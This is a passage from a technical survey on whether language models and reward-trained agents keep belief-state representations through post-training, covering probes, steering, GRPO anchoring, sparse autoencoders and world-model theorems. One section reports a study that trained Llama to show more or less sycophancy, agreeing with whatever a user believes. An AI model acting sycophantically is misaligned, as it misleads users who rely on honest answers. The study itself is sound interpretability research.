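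In such a stream, both the probabilities of the process and its current hidden state are unknown. The probabilities stay fixed, so evidence about them accumulates, but the hidden state keeps changing, so the belief about it depends mostly on recent tokens. Accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model keeps a belief state, because the model could instead look up what followed the last few tokens when they appeared earlier in the stream. In a stream of 20,000 tokens with three possible values, each six-token string appears 27 times on average, which is often enough for a decent forecast.

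In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in language models' activations. In their protocol, which Li and colleagues later reused, a model reads 20,000 tokens from one of six hidden Markov models. The researchers calculate the exact belief from the true probabilities and use linear probes at every layer to try to recover it. Li and colleagues report that the probes recovered the belief geometry in open language models, including components that don't affect the next-token prediction. Interventions on the activations also showed that the models use this geometry. The components that don't affect the prediction are the most informative part of this result, because a model that only looked up likely next tokens would not need to represent them.

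In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve rather than a triangle, and varying the standard deviation produced another curve. A linear probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked well only near those means.

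The curvature affected how well interventions worked. Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, and the forecast's spread was much too large when its mean reached 500. Moving activations along the curve kept the spread close to the intended value. A straight-line intervention can therefore fail even when the model uses the information. This matters for any comparison that repeats the same intervention after post-training.

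The curve is consistent with a belief simplex, since normal distributions with different means also form a curve in the simplex of all distributions over the numbers 0 to 999. The study identifies the model's belief with its next-number forecast and doesn't look for distinctions that only later forecasts would reveal, so it doesn't show that the activations contain more than the next-number forecast. The analysis covers base models without fine-tuning.

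### Beliefs about ordinary text

If a researcher plants a hidden variable in natural-looking text, they can calculate the correct belief about its value. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction followed a Markov chain arranged as a ring. It stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate the probability of Gemma producing each token under each of the eight directions, and so could use Bayes' rule to compute the exact belief about which direction was active.

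A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on these documents learned to represent that belief, with a probe R² of 0.49. The probe's most likely state was the true one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. Even the ideal observer has little evidence. Each token supplies 0.05 to 0.1 nats, or 1 to 2 nats over the 20 tokens that a state typically lasts, and identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 2.1 nats.

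Most of the probe's score doesn't depend on the network having learned the ring. Jerpelea trained a control network on documents in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, and the probe on that network reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. The first network scored higher because it had learned that only two states can follow a switch. The two networks scored the same before the first switch in a document, where this information doesn't help. Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses the belief.

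Finding a belief state that no one planted is harder. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for this kind of search, express a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped features with related directions from the 16,384 for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Levinson then looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, the simplexes for three and four states, and found 13 candidates. The corners of one triangle, for example, seemed to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text.

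A group of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief if each feature covers a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners, in the interior, or both. None of three randomly assembled groups passed, but if random groups passed as often as the candidates, all three would still fail 23% of the time. A position in a triangle also consists of two independent numbers, so it may predict better than one feature just because it carries more information.

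Levinson could test only one of the five successful candidates by intervention, because another language model couldn't reliably recognise text from the corners of the other four. That candidate was the triangle for grammatical person. Steering towards one of its corners produced text of the matching kind with a score of 0.42, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. But position in the triangle predicted better than the best feature only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would express uncertainty, it predicted better for just 16% of the tokens tested. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require datasets with verifiable labels for such variables.

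Work on stories uses the word "belief" more loosely. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a story after each sentence and asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how well each of six emotions described it. Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story, and steering the activations changed the ratings. The probes predict the model's own average rating rather than a correct belief. The average also hides uncertainty, because a model that puts all its probability on 5 has the same average as one that splits it equally between 0 and 10.

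In-context streams are therefore the best way to compare full-sized language models before and after post-training. They are artificial, but they provide an exact belief state to compare with the model's representation, and they include distinctions that the next token doesn't reveal.

### Three pairs of Qwen models

Li and colleagues ran the in-context protocol on the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. They excluded a base model from another family before making any comparison, because its in-context forecasts did not converge to the Bayesian ones.

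Post-training hardly changed how well probes could recover the belief. At the best layer, R² was between 0.85 and 0.99, and it differed by at most 0.05 between the versions before and after post-training. For the next-token-invisible component, the difference was at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model. Steering along the probed directions changed the predictions after post-training as it had before.

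Li and colleagues tested the probe for the invisible component on a separate stream from the one used to train it. Neighbouring positions in a stream have similar beliefs, especially when the hidden state changes slowly, so a probe tested on positions between its training positions could score well just by matching them to their neighbours. The probe's penalty on large weights can exaggerate a loss but is unlikely to hide one.

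The later layers became more compressed even though the belief remained readable. The study measures compression by effective rank, which is *e* raised to the entropy of the normalised singular values of the activations. Activations spread evenly over 100 directions have an effective rank of 100, and the value approaches 1 as a single direction comes to dominate. Effective rank fell by 12 to 19% in the later half of the network. Over the same pairs, the invisible component's share of variance rose by 9 to 40%, so post-training was compressing other directions.

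These results don't show that the belief survives direct reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) reports that the largest Qwen3 models went through reinforcement learning, but the smaller ones, including the 1.7B and 4B models, were trained by distillation. They were first trained on answers written by larger models, then trained to match a larger model's probabilities at each token of answers they generated themselves.

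Distillation is more like pretraining than like training on reward. The smaller model still learns to predict the next token, but it now predicts what the larger model would write. Distillation also trains it to copy the larger model's preferences among equally good continuations, which wouldn't affect a score for the finished answer. So for two of the three pairs, the comparison shows that belief tracking survives distillation from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. The 2025 report predates Qwen3.5-4B, so it doesn't establish how that model was trained.

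The comparison has a second limit, which would apply even to a model trained directly on reward. Nothing indicates that post-training included streams like these, so it did not particularly favor keeping one part of the belief over another. The models kept a general ability to infer an unfamiliar process from a prompt. Testing whether distinctions that don't affect reward survive requires a reward that depends on only one part of the belief.

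### A reward for the class of the letter

Li and colleagues built this test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The prompt contains a stream from the separable process used for the small networks, with its six tokens written as letters, two per class. A marker follows about one letter in five, and the model must then name the next letter. The reward depends only on whether its answer belongs to the right class.

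The model has to work out the process while reading, so training uses only the markers in the second half of a 2,048-token context, about 170 per prompt. GRPO updates low-rank adapters, which add a rank-32 correction to each of the model's weight matrices. Each correction can change its matrix's output in only 32 independent directions. Switching off the adapters restores the base model, whose preferences serve as the anchor. Most runs lasted 1,000 steps.

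The main measurement is again the slope of the trained model's log-odds within a class against the base model's, where 1 means no change.

| Anchor strength | Training steps | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 or more | 1,000 | 1.00–1.08 |
| β = 0.04 | 1,000 | about 6–9 |
| β = 0.04, one run continued | 10,000 | back to about 1 |
| β = 0 | 1,000 | about 10–20 |
| β = 0, one run continued | 5,000 | 17.4, up from 15.0 |

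Without an anchor, training strongly amplified the models' initial preferences. Suppose the base model gives one letter a probability of 0.6 within its class after one history and 0.4 after another. A slope of 15 changes these to 0.998 and 0.002. In the small transformers, the collapse described earlier would change both to about 0.99. Both policies put nearly all of the class's probability on one letter, but in the language model, which letter that is still depends on the history.

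The language model's choice therefore still depends on the nuisance variable, although the reward ignores it. This outcome fits none of the three fates defined earlier, because the information is still present, it still affects the choice, and its share of the variance rose to between 1.1 and 2.8 times the base value under amplification. With an anchor of β = 0.3, that share instead fell to between 0.33 and 0.49 times the base value while the preferences returned to normal, which matches the rescaling in small networks.

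However, the output is no longer an accurate forecast. The base model's log-odds within a class were smaller than an exact Bayesian observer's, at 0.63 to 0.72 of the correct size, so multiplying them by 15 makes them about ten times too large. The probabilities would be badly wrong even if a probe could recover the belief perfectly and the decision depended on every part of it.

With the weak anchor (β = 0.04), the slope was still several times too high after 1,000 steps and returned to the base level only between steps 4,000 and 10,000. A training run that stops early can therefore be far from the anchored optimum. This timing comes from a single continued run, so it may not be typical.

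In every run, both the visible and the invisible parts of the kernel were at least as recoverable after training as before. Erasure in the small networks required long training with weight decay, which the language-model experiments did not include, so these results don't show that language models resist erasure better than small networks do.

Effective rank again did not show what happened to the information. In the 1.7B model, it fell by 16 to 61% whether the kernel's share of the variance grew or shrank.

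### Why language models sharpened instead of collapsing

In both kinds of model, reward training without an anchor first exaggerates the preference the model already has after each history. In the small transformers trained on the separable process, a shift towards the same token after every history then became dominant before the reward stopped improving. This shift never became dominant in the language models, where the reward stopped improving after about 300 steps and extending one run to 5,000 steps only slightly increased the exaggeration.

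Li and colleagues suggest that the update amplifies a computation the language model already performs. The base model names a letter at the marker using an in-context forecast that distinguishes both the class and the letter within it. Making that forecast more extreme increases the reward by making the best class more likely, but it also exaggerates the preference among letters within the class. This would explain the direction of the change, but not why the common shift didn't dominate.

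The activations at the marker also changed differently in the language model and the small transformers. Before training, the activations were nearly the same for every history, and this shared average accounted for 99.7% of their mean squared size in the language model. After unanchored training it still accounted for 80 to 95%, although the component that carries the class had grown by a factor of 31 to 110. The small transformers lost most of their shared average within 300 steps. This difference could be a consequence of the different outcomes instead of their cause.

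Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- **Adapters.** Updating all the weights in the last eight layers produced a slope of 19.9, compared with 16.0 for adapters. In the small networks, runs with adapters collapsed just as full training did.
- **Sampling noise and scaling.** At β = 0.04, where GRPO reached a slope of 9.4, the exact gradient reached 3.2 and the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation reached 4.5. Both amplified less than GRPO, but in the same direction.
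- **Lost next-token prediction.** An added next-token loss restored the forecasts at ordinary positions but left the amplification at the marker in place.

Some small networks also sharpened on Mess3 and the entangled process, but their slopes reached only about 2, compared with 10 to 20 in the language models.

Li and colleagues leave open why amplification is the easier direction for a pretrained language model. The language models differ from the small transformers in size and pretraining data. They also inferred the process from the prompt, whereas the small transformers learned one process in their weights. Pretraining a small transformer on many processes, so that it also had to infer the current one, would show whether inferring the process is enough to prevent the collapse.

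## Other before-and-after comparisons of language models

Most comparisons of models before and after reward training use ordinary prompts, for which nobody can calculate the correct belief. Researchers instead measure how far the activations have moved, whether a known direction has turned, or how evenly the activations' variance is spread across directions. Most of these comparisons show little change, but one shows a large change.

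### Models that barely moved

The most detailed comparison follows individual features through training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted one sparse autoencoder to the pooled activations of a model and its later checkpoints, because separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would number their features differently. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They then compared each feature's average activation at the end of the prompt before and after training.

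Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest change rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. The paper also lists changes of 0.11 to 0.81 for some of the same features, so the rise with depth is more informative than the absolute values. The features that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step. Those that became less active respond to connecting words and to the things and units mentioned in a problem.

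The reward explains much of this pattern, because an answer earned it only if it was correct and inside a required wrapper. Training raised accuracy by that standard from 5.0% to 17.5%, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when the wrapper was ignored, so it had mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find. Adding the directions of the amplified features to the original model's activations, without any training, raised accuracy by the stricter standard to 19.2%.

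A small drift in these features doesn't show that the model kept a particular distinction, because drift compares averages over prompts. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 when some hidden variable is true and 0 when it is false, on half the prompts each. If training changed the activation to 0.5 on every prompt, the average would stay the same, but the feature would no longer carry any information. The autoencoder also leaves about half the variance of the activations unexplained, and that half could include the representation of a belief.

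Comparing the models only at the end of the prompt may also miss differences that appear while they write their solutions. Du and colleagues identified a group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. These features stay active while the trained model writes its solution but fade while the original model writes.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested how well a linear approximation around the base model predicts a trained model's outputs. For each output score, they took its slope with respect to every weight in the base model, multiplied each slope by the actual change in that weight, and added the results to the original score. This linearization is accurate when the weight changes are small enough that the slopes stay nearly constant. Four publicly released reward-trained models differed from their linearizations by a KL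 divergence of 0.04 to 0.125, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two supervised models. The main directions of the activations also rotated less under reward training than under supervised training.

These results don't require a KL penalty, since the slopes also changed little in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which the team trained without one. The approximation began to break down only when the team extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, during which the model also gradually lost the ability to solve easier ones. The comparison with supervised training doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the models also differ in their data and amount of training. Three of the four reward-trained models also started from distilled models, so the comparison doesn't capture what distillation changed.

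A linearization can also be accurate when a belief no longer affects the model's decision. Suppose training changes only the final layer, which multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights. The output scores are linear in those weights, so the linearization is exact however much they change. If training sets the weights on one part of the belief to zero, that part remains in the activations but no longer affects the output, which is pure rerouting. Neither of the team's tests would detect a departure from the base model.

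The smallest change among these comparisons appeared in a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), which tests whether a probe that detects harmful requests in a base model still works on models derived from it. The run included four models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of models trained from their bases by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, where 1 means the same direction. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

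### Why a small movement can hide a loss

A model could lose part of a belief during training and still show the cosine of 0.9998 that Tsatsos reports. Activations for different inputs usually share a large common component, which dominates the cosine. In the language model that Li, Zheng and colleagues trained to name letters, differences between histories made up 0.3% of the mean squared size of the activations at the marker. Deleting a component with 0.04% of an activation's squared length gives a cosine of 0.9998. In activations like these, training could therefore erase more than a tenth of the variance between histories without lowering the cosine below that value.

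Tsatsos's data rule this out for harmfulness. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the corresponding direction in the base model, and subtracting the averages removes the component they share. A belief state would need a similar check, with probes and interventions for the specific distinctions that the reward ignores.

### A model that moved much further

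Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly released version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics problems. The test used 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. At each layer, Nabi calculated the direction from the average activation for factual questions to the average for mathematics problems. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.45 across layers (an angle of about 63 degrees) and fell to 0.17 near the middle of the network. The cosine between the two models' activations was 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last.

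A newly fitted probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart perfectly both before and after training, with an AUC of 1.00 each time. This is weak evidence that internal information survived, because the prompt itself supplies the distinction, as with the tic-tac-toe boards. A classifier given only the words of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.99.

The large movement is harder to explain. The type of measurement can't explain it, because Nabi and Tsatsos both report cosines between two models' activations on the same prompts. Depth can't explain it either. Nabi's model moved furthest in its last layer, but even in its first layer the cosine fell short of 1 by 0.013, more than 60 times the largest shortfall in Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning models.

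Where the activations were measured may explain part of the gap. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, whereas Nabi used the last token of a formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Reward training acts directly on the model's output at that position. In the letter-naming experiments, training without an anchor changed the activations at the marker enough to shrink the common component's share.

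Training length can't be compared, because Nabi doesn't report how long the released model was trained, its learning rate or whether it had an anchor. The number of steps would be a poor guide anyway, since in the autoencoder study about 86% of the increase in feature activations came within the first 50 of 600 steps.

The most likely explanation is something in the undocumented recipe. Averaged over all layers, the activations of Nabi's model had a cosine of 0.76 with those of the base. Tsatsos found cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 for models that DeepSeek had distilled by supervised training on 800,000 examples, so Nabi's model had changed about as much as models do under heavy supervised fine-tuning. A high learning rate or an unreported supervised stage could cause this. Leaving out the anchor would probably not be enough, because the model that Nguyen and colleagues trained without one changed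 little. Small size is probably not enough either, since two of the released models that they could linearize accurately have only 1.5 billion parameters.

The distilled models also show that an old probe can still work after a rotation. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the unchanged base-model probe moved by only −0.011 to +0.010. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. That fraction is 82% at 35 degrees, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to 0.89, and 45% at 63 degrees, which would lower it to 0.75. The probes did somewhat better than this predicts, probably because part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely vary.

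Frozen probes can therefore fail, as they did in the small networks, or keep working, depending partly on how far the direction has turned. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety and found that most turned by similar amounts, so the effect of distillation was not specific to the safety direction. Nabi has no comparable control, so it is unclear whether GRPO reorganised this distinction in particular or moved everything.

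### Rewriting and reweighting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, propose that supervised fine-tuning rewrites the geometry behind a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly reweights the existing geometry. They studied getting stuck in repetitive text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user appears to believe). For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen neurons whose activations predict it, then found the directions that hold 90% of those neurons' variance. They call this subspace a chart. Rewriting moves the chart, while reweighting leaves it in place but changes how often the model's activations enter it or how strongly they affect the output.

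The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour. After supervised training, the overlap with the base model's chart averaged 0.745, where 1 means the same subspace, and the angle averaged 25 degrees. After reward optimisation, the averages were 0.939 and 8 degrees.

However, according to an appendix, "reward optimization" in these runs means DPO. DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of answers with an anchored objective, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model learns from its own scored outputs, especially without an anchor. The DPO runs also changed the behaviour much less.

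| Behaviour and method | Overlap with base chart (trained up, trained down) | Behaviour score when trained up | Behaviour score when trained down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, supervised | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Sycophancy, supervised | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Supervised training produced a gap of more than 0.3 between the models trained in opposite directions. With DPO, the gap for sycophancy was 0.04, and the model trained to repeat itself more repeated itself slightly less than the model trained to repeat itself less. The charts may have stayed in place because DPO changed the models' behaviour so little. Comparing the two methods at the same change in behaviour would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of how much behaviour changed.

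Rewriting doesn't imply a loss of information either. When Wang and colleagues applied the base model's chart to the supervised models' activations, it still separated the presence of the behaviour from its absence 81 to 97% as strongly as a newly fitted chart did. A chart consists of the directions with the most variance, so it can also move when training changes the variances but not the information.

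### Compressed spectra

Other researchers measure how variance spreads over all directions instead of studying particular behaviours. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of post-training. They measured this spread as effective rank, calculated from the variances of the last layer's activations at the final token. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

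They connect this fall to less varied output. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. The evidence for the connection is correlational. It also concerns the range of solutions a model produces, which can narrow while the model still represents everything it did before.

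Effective rank is a poor detector of lost information because it responds mainly to the largest variances. If activations spread equally over 100 directions, deleting one direction lowers the effective rank only from 100 to 99. Making one direction ten times larger instead lowers it to about 20, although no information is lost. The same limitation applies to any measure of variance, by the rescaling theorem.

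An experiment in the same paper shows how much low-variance directions can matter. The researchers removed or kept the ten highest-variance directions in several pretrained models and tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer choices.

| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Ten largest directions removed | Only ten largest directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
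| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

Removing the directions with the most variance barely changed accuracy, while keeping only those directions pushed it below chance. A model could therefore compress its activations heavily and still keep the information the task requires in the low-variance directions, which fits the results for the three Qwen pairs.

A rising effective rank is also poor evidence that a model has kept its beliefs. Effective rank rose in Tülu during supervised fine-tuning, but in the small networks this kind of training left decisions least dependent on the distinctions that the reward ignored.

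## Agents trained on reward: do they keep or build a model of their environment?

Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned to predict before they learned from reward, so any representations that remained could be left over from pretraining. An agent trained without a prediction loss shows more clearly what reward can sustain by itself. If reward alone leads such an agent to track the state of its environment, that is a reason to expect reward training to preserve a belief state that pretraining has already built.

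### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. They define this model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The definition does not include a representation of the current state.

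The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current state in full. A goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, or to be in it at the next step. A goal can also be a chain of goals or a choice between them, and its depth n is the number of links in its longest chain. The agent can be suboptimal, but on every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

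The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) at depth 501 still reveals P to within 0.1. The estimate can miss rare transitions, because for P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice P.

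The extraction method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. Suppose both goals involve trying action a in state s 100 times. The first is to see s′ at most k times, and the second is to see it more than k times. A good agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. As k rises, it switches from the second goal to the first when k passes about 100 × P, where P is the probability that a leads from s to s′. If the agent switches near k = 30, P is about 0.3. More trials give a finer estimate, so the error shrinks as the goals get deeper.

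Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average shortfall from the best possible success rate was at most 4%.

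### What the theorem leaves open

Training on a narrow reward doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Extracting transition probabilities requires the agent's choices under many different goals, but a model trained only to name the class of a letter has one goal, and its policy could fit many different sets of probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action immediately achieves or misses, its policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability. The one-token decisions in the small-network experiments are of this kind. A language model post-trained on thousands of different long tasks comes closer to the theorem's conditions, although it would be hard to verify a success rate for every goal up to some depth.

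The theorem also doesn't imply that a probe will find anything. It concerns what someone could work out from the policy, which lists a choice for each history and goal. A lookup table with the right entries would meet the theorem's conditions without having any activations to probe. A network that meets them might store the transition probabilities linearly, nonlinearly, or only implicitly in how it responds to each goal. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

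For belief states, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent fully observes its environment. An agent that sees the current state doesn't need to infer it, and the theorem concerns only what happens next. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in a partly observed environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to that case. But a guarantee that depends on competence at many goals still doesn't cover distinctions that none of those goals require.

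### Recurrent agents trained from scratch

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used Q-learning to train recurrent networks from reward alone in partly observed environments. In Q-learning, the network estimates the total future reward from each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The networks were not trained to predict the next observation.

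One task was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 squares long. The first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. The researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the exact belief. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, and its maximum in this maze was 6.67 bits. The estimate rose during training to about 6.5 bits in the best networks, and no network below 5 bits achieved the highest return. Across networks and training stages, mutual information and return correlated at 0.82.

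In a second task, the agent climbed a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. In a harder version, where the direction it faced was also hidden, the correlation was 0.60, and returns rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

Five bits is more than the maze seems to require, since remembering whether the treasure is up or down takes only one. Q-learning explains at least part of the difference. Each step of delay reduces the value of the treasure by 2%, so a reward of 4 is worth about 1.8 from 40 steps away and 3.3 from 10 steps away. To estimate these values, the network has to track its position as well as the direction of the treasure. GRPO doesn't train a network to estimate values, so it doesn't create this particular need for a detailed belief.

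The most relevant experiment added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them along with everything else. During training, the GRU's information about the relevant variables rose and its information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. Some information about the irrelevant variables remained. With four of them, the network still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

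This matches the result for the GRUs that Li, Zheng and colleagues post-trained, which lost much of the information not visible in next-token predictions when the objective didn't need it. Mutual information also has an advantage over variance as a measure, because stretching or shrinking the activations doesn't change its true value. But Lambrechts and colleagues had to estimate it by training another network, which could miss information in directions along which the activations had become very small. Some of the apparent loss might therefore be due to rescaling.

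### The same agents with and without a prediction loss

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks and has to work out which one it currently faces. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared two similar agents in this setting to isolate what learning to predict adds. Both passed their history through a recurrent network and then a narrow layer, the bottleneck. In one agent, reward trained every part. In the other, the recurrent network and bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and the reward signal trained only the part that chose actions.

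The tasks had known optimal beliefs. In the Tiger task, one door hides a tiger (−100 points) and the other a treasure (+10). The agent can listen for an unreliable clue, at a loss of 1 point. In a harder version, the tiger moves. Other tasks included slot machines with unknown payouts and a cart that had to find a hidden goal.

The researchers trained one map from the network's states to the exact beliefs and another from the beliefs to the network's states. They then measured the error of each map and how much return the agent lost when it acted on the mapped states. They needed both maps because a flexible enough map can compute the belief even from an untrained recurrent layer, whose state keeps a jumbled record of the whole history. The reverse map fails for such a layer because the belief doesn't contain all the irrelevant detail in that record.

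On most tasks both agents earned nearly the best possible return, but only the predictive agent's bottleneck closely matched the belief in both directions. Only the predictive agent came near the best return on the hardest Tiger task and on a slot-machine task with ten ordinary arms and an eleventh whose payout reveals which of the ten is best. The agent trained only on reward learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use the information it revealed.

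The difference also showed when the task changed. After training on a task with a moving tiger and clues that were right 70% of the time, the agents faced clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent scored −15.9 on average, close to the best possible, and the other scored −25.6.

The comparison shows that training on reward can produce near-optimal behaviour without the compact belief that training on prediction produces. It doesn't show that reward destroys a belief, since neither agent began with one. A poor match from belief to network means that the network carries extra detail, and it may still contain the belief. In most of these tasks, nearly all of the belief affects future reward, so a reward-trained agent could safely discard little of it.

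In a control that comes closer to post-training, Kuo and colleagues trained the predictive network on the reward signal as well as the prediction loss. On most tasks this barely changed how well the bottleneck matched the belief, but in the task with the informative eleventh arm, it increased the loss of return in one direction by 0.11. Reward training can therefore leave the belief representation mostly intact, at least when prediction training continues throughout.

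### Adding prediction to language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing commands or messages and reading the responses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for such agents, distinguishes between using reinforcement learning to reward an agent for succeeding at its task and using it to reward the agent for predicting its environment well. Only the first use is directly relevant to whether a world model survives training on task reward.

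*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen team, 2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate terminals, websites, phones and other environments, with a final stage of reinforcement learning. The models simulated these environments better than existing frontier models, and the Qwen team credits the final stage with making the simulations more faithful. But that stage rewarded accurate simulation, so this is an example of the second use and doesn't show what task reward does to a world model.

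Other studies combine prediction with task reward. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which comes before task-reward training. The model reads the history and a proposed action, then predicts what the environment will return. For text observations, a separate network turns the prediction and the real outcome into vectors, and the model receives a reward if the vectors are similar enough. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds prediction during task-reward training. The agent learns to predict the next observation from an action and to infer the action from the observations before and after it. The weight of both losses declines to zero by the end of training.

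The table gives success rates on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), τ²-Bench (customer service) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

| Prediction training | Benchmark | Task reward alone, % | With prediction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWML beforehand | ALFWorld | 81.0 | 87.9 |
| RWML beforehand | τ²-Bench | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Next-token prediction of the same outcomes, beforehand | ALFWorld | 81.0 | 80.4 |
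| Next-token prediction of the same outcomes, beforehand | τ²-Bench | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| EnvRL losses alongside, 1.5B model | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| EnvRL losses alongside, 1.5B model | WebShop | 56.8 | 67.0 |

The RWML results suggest that training a model to predict outcomes improves its knowledge of its environment, but they don't show that training on task reward neglects or damages that knowledge. Before RWML or task-reward training, the models predicted only 16.8% of outcomes correctly on ALFWorld and 18.9% on τ²-Bench, so they had little knowledge of these environments to lose. RWML raised these figures to 76.2% and 73.8%. Human judges, who didn't know which model had made each prediction, applied a stricter standard and found a similar improvement. The accuracy comparison leaves out the model trained on task reward alone, which might have become better or worse at prediction.

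The gain seems to come from prediction itself. Before any task reward, training on the same data with a reward only for correct formatting raised ALFWorld success from 13.0% to 15.1%, while RWML raised it to 32.6%. But training the model to predict the outcomes word for word, without any reasoning, reduced success to 2.8%, and after later task-reward training the model did slightly worse than it would have without the prediction training.

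The EnvRL ablations also complicate a simple account of world models. On ALFWorld, success was 72.8% with task reward alone, 73.5% with only the loss for predicting the next observation, and 71.9% with only the loss for inferring actions. The two losses clearly helped there only when combined. On WebShop, the loss for inferring actions alone produced most of the gain, reaching 66.0%. Keeping both losses at full weight to the end worked less well than phasing them out, so the agents didn't seem to need continuous prediction training to retain what they had learned.

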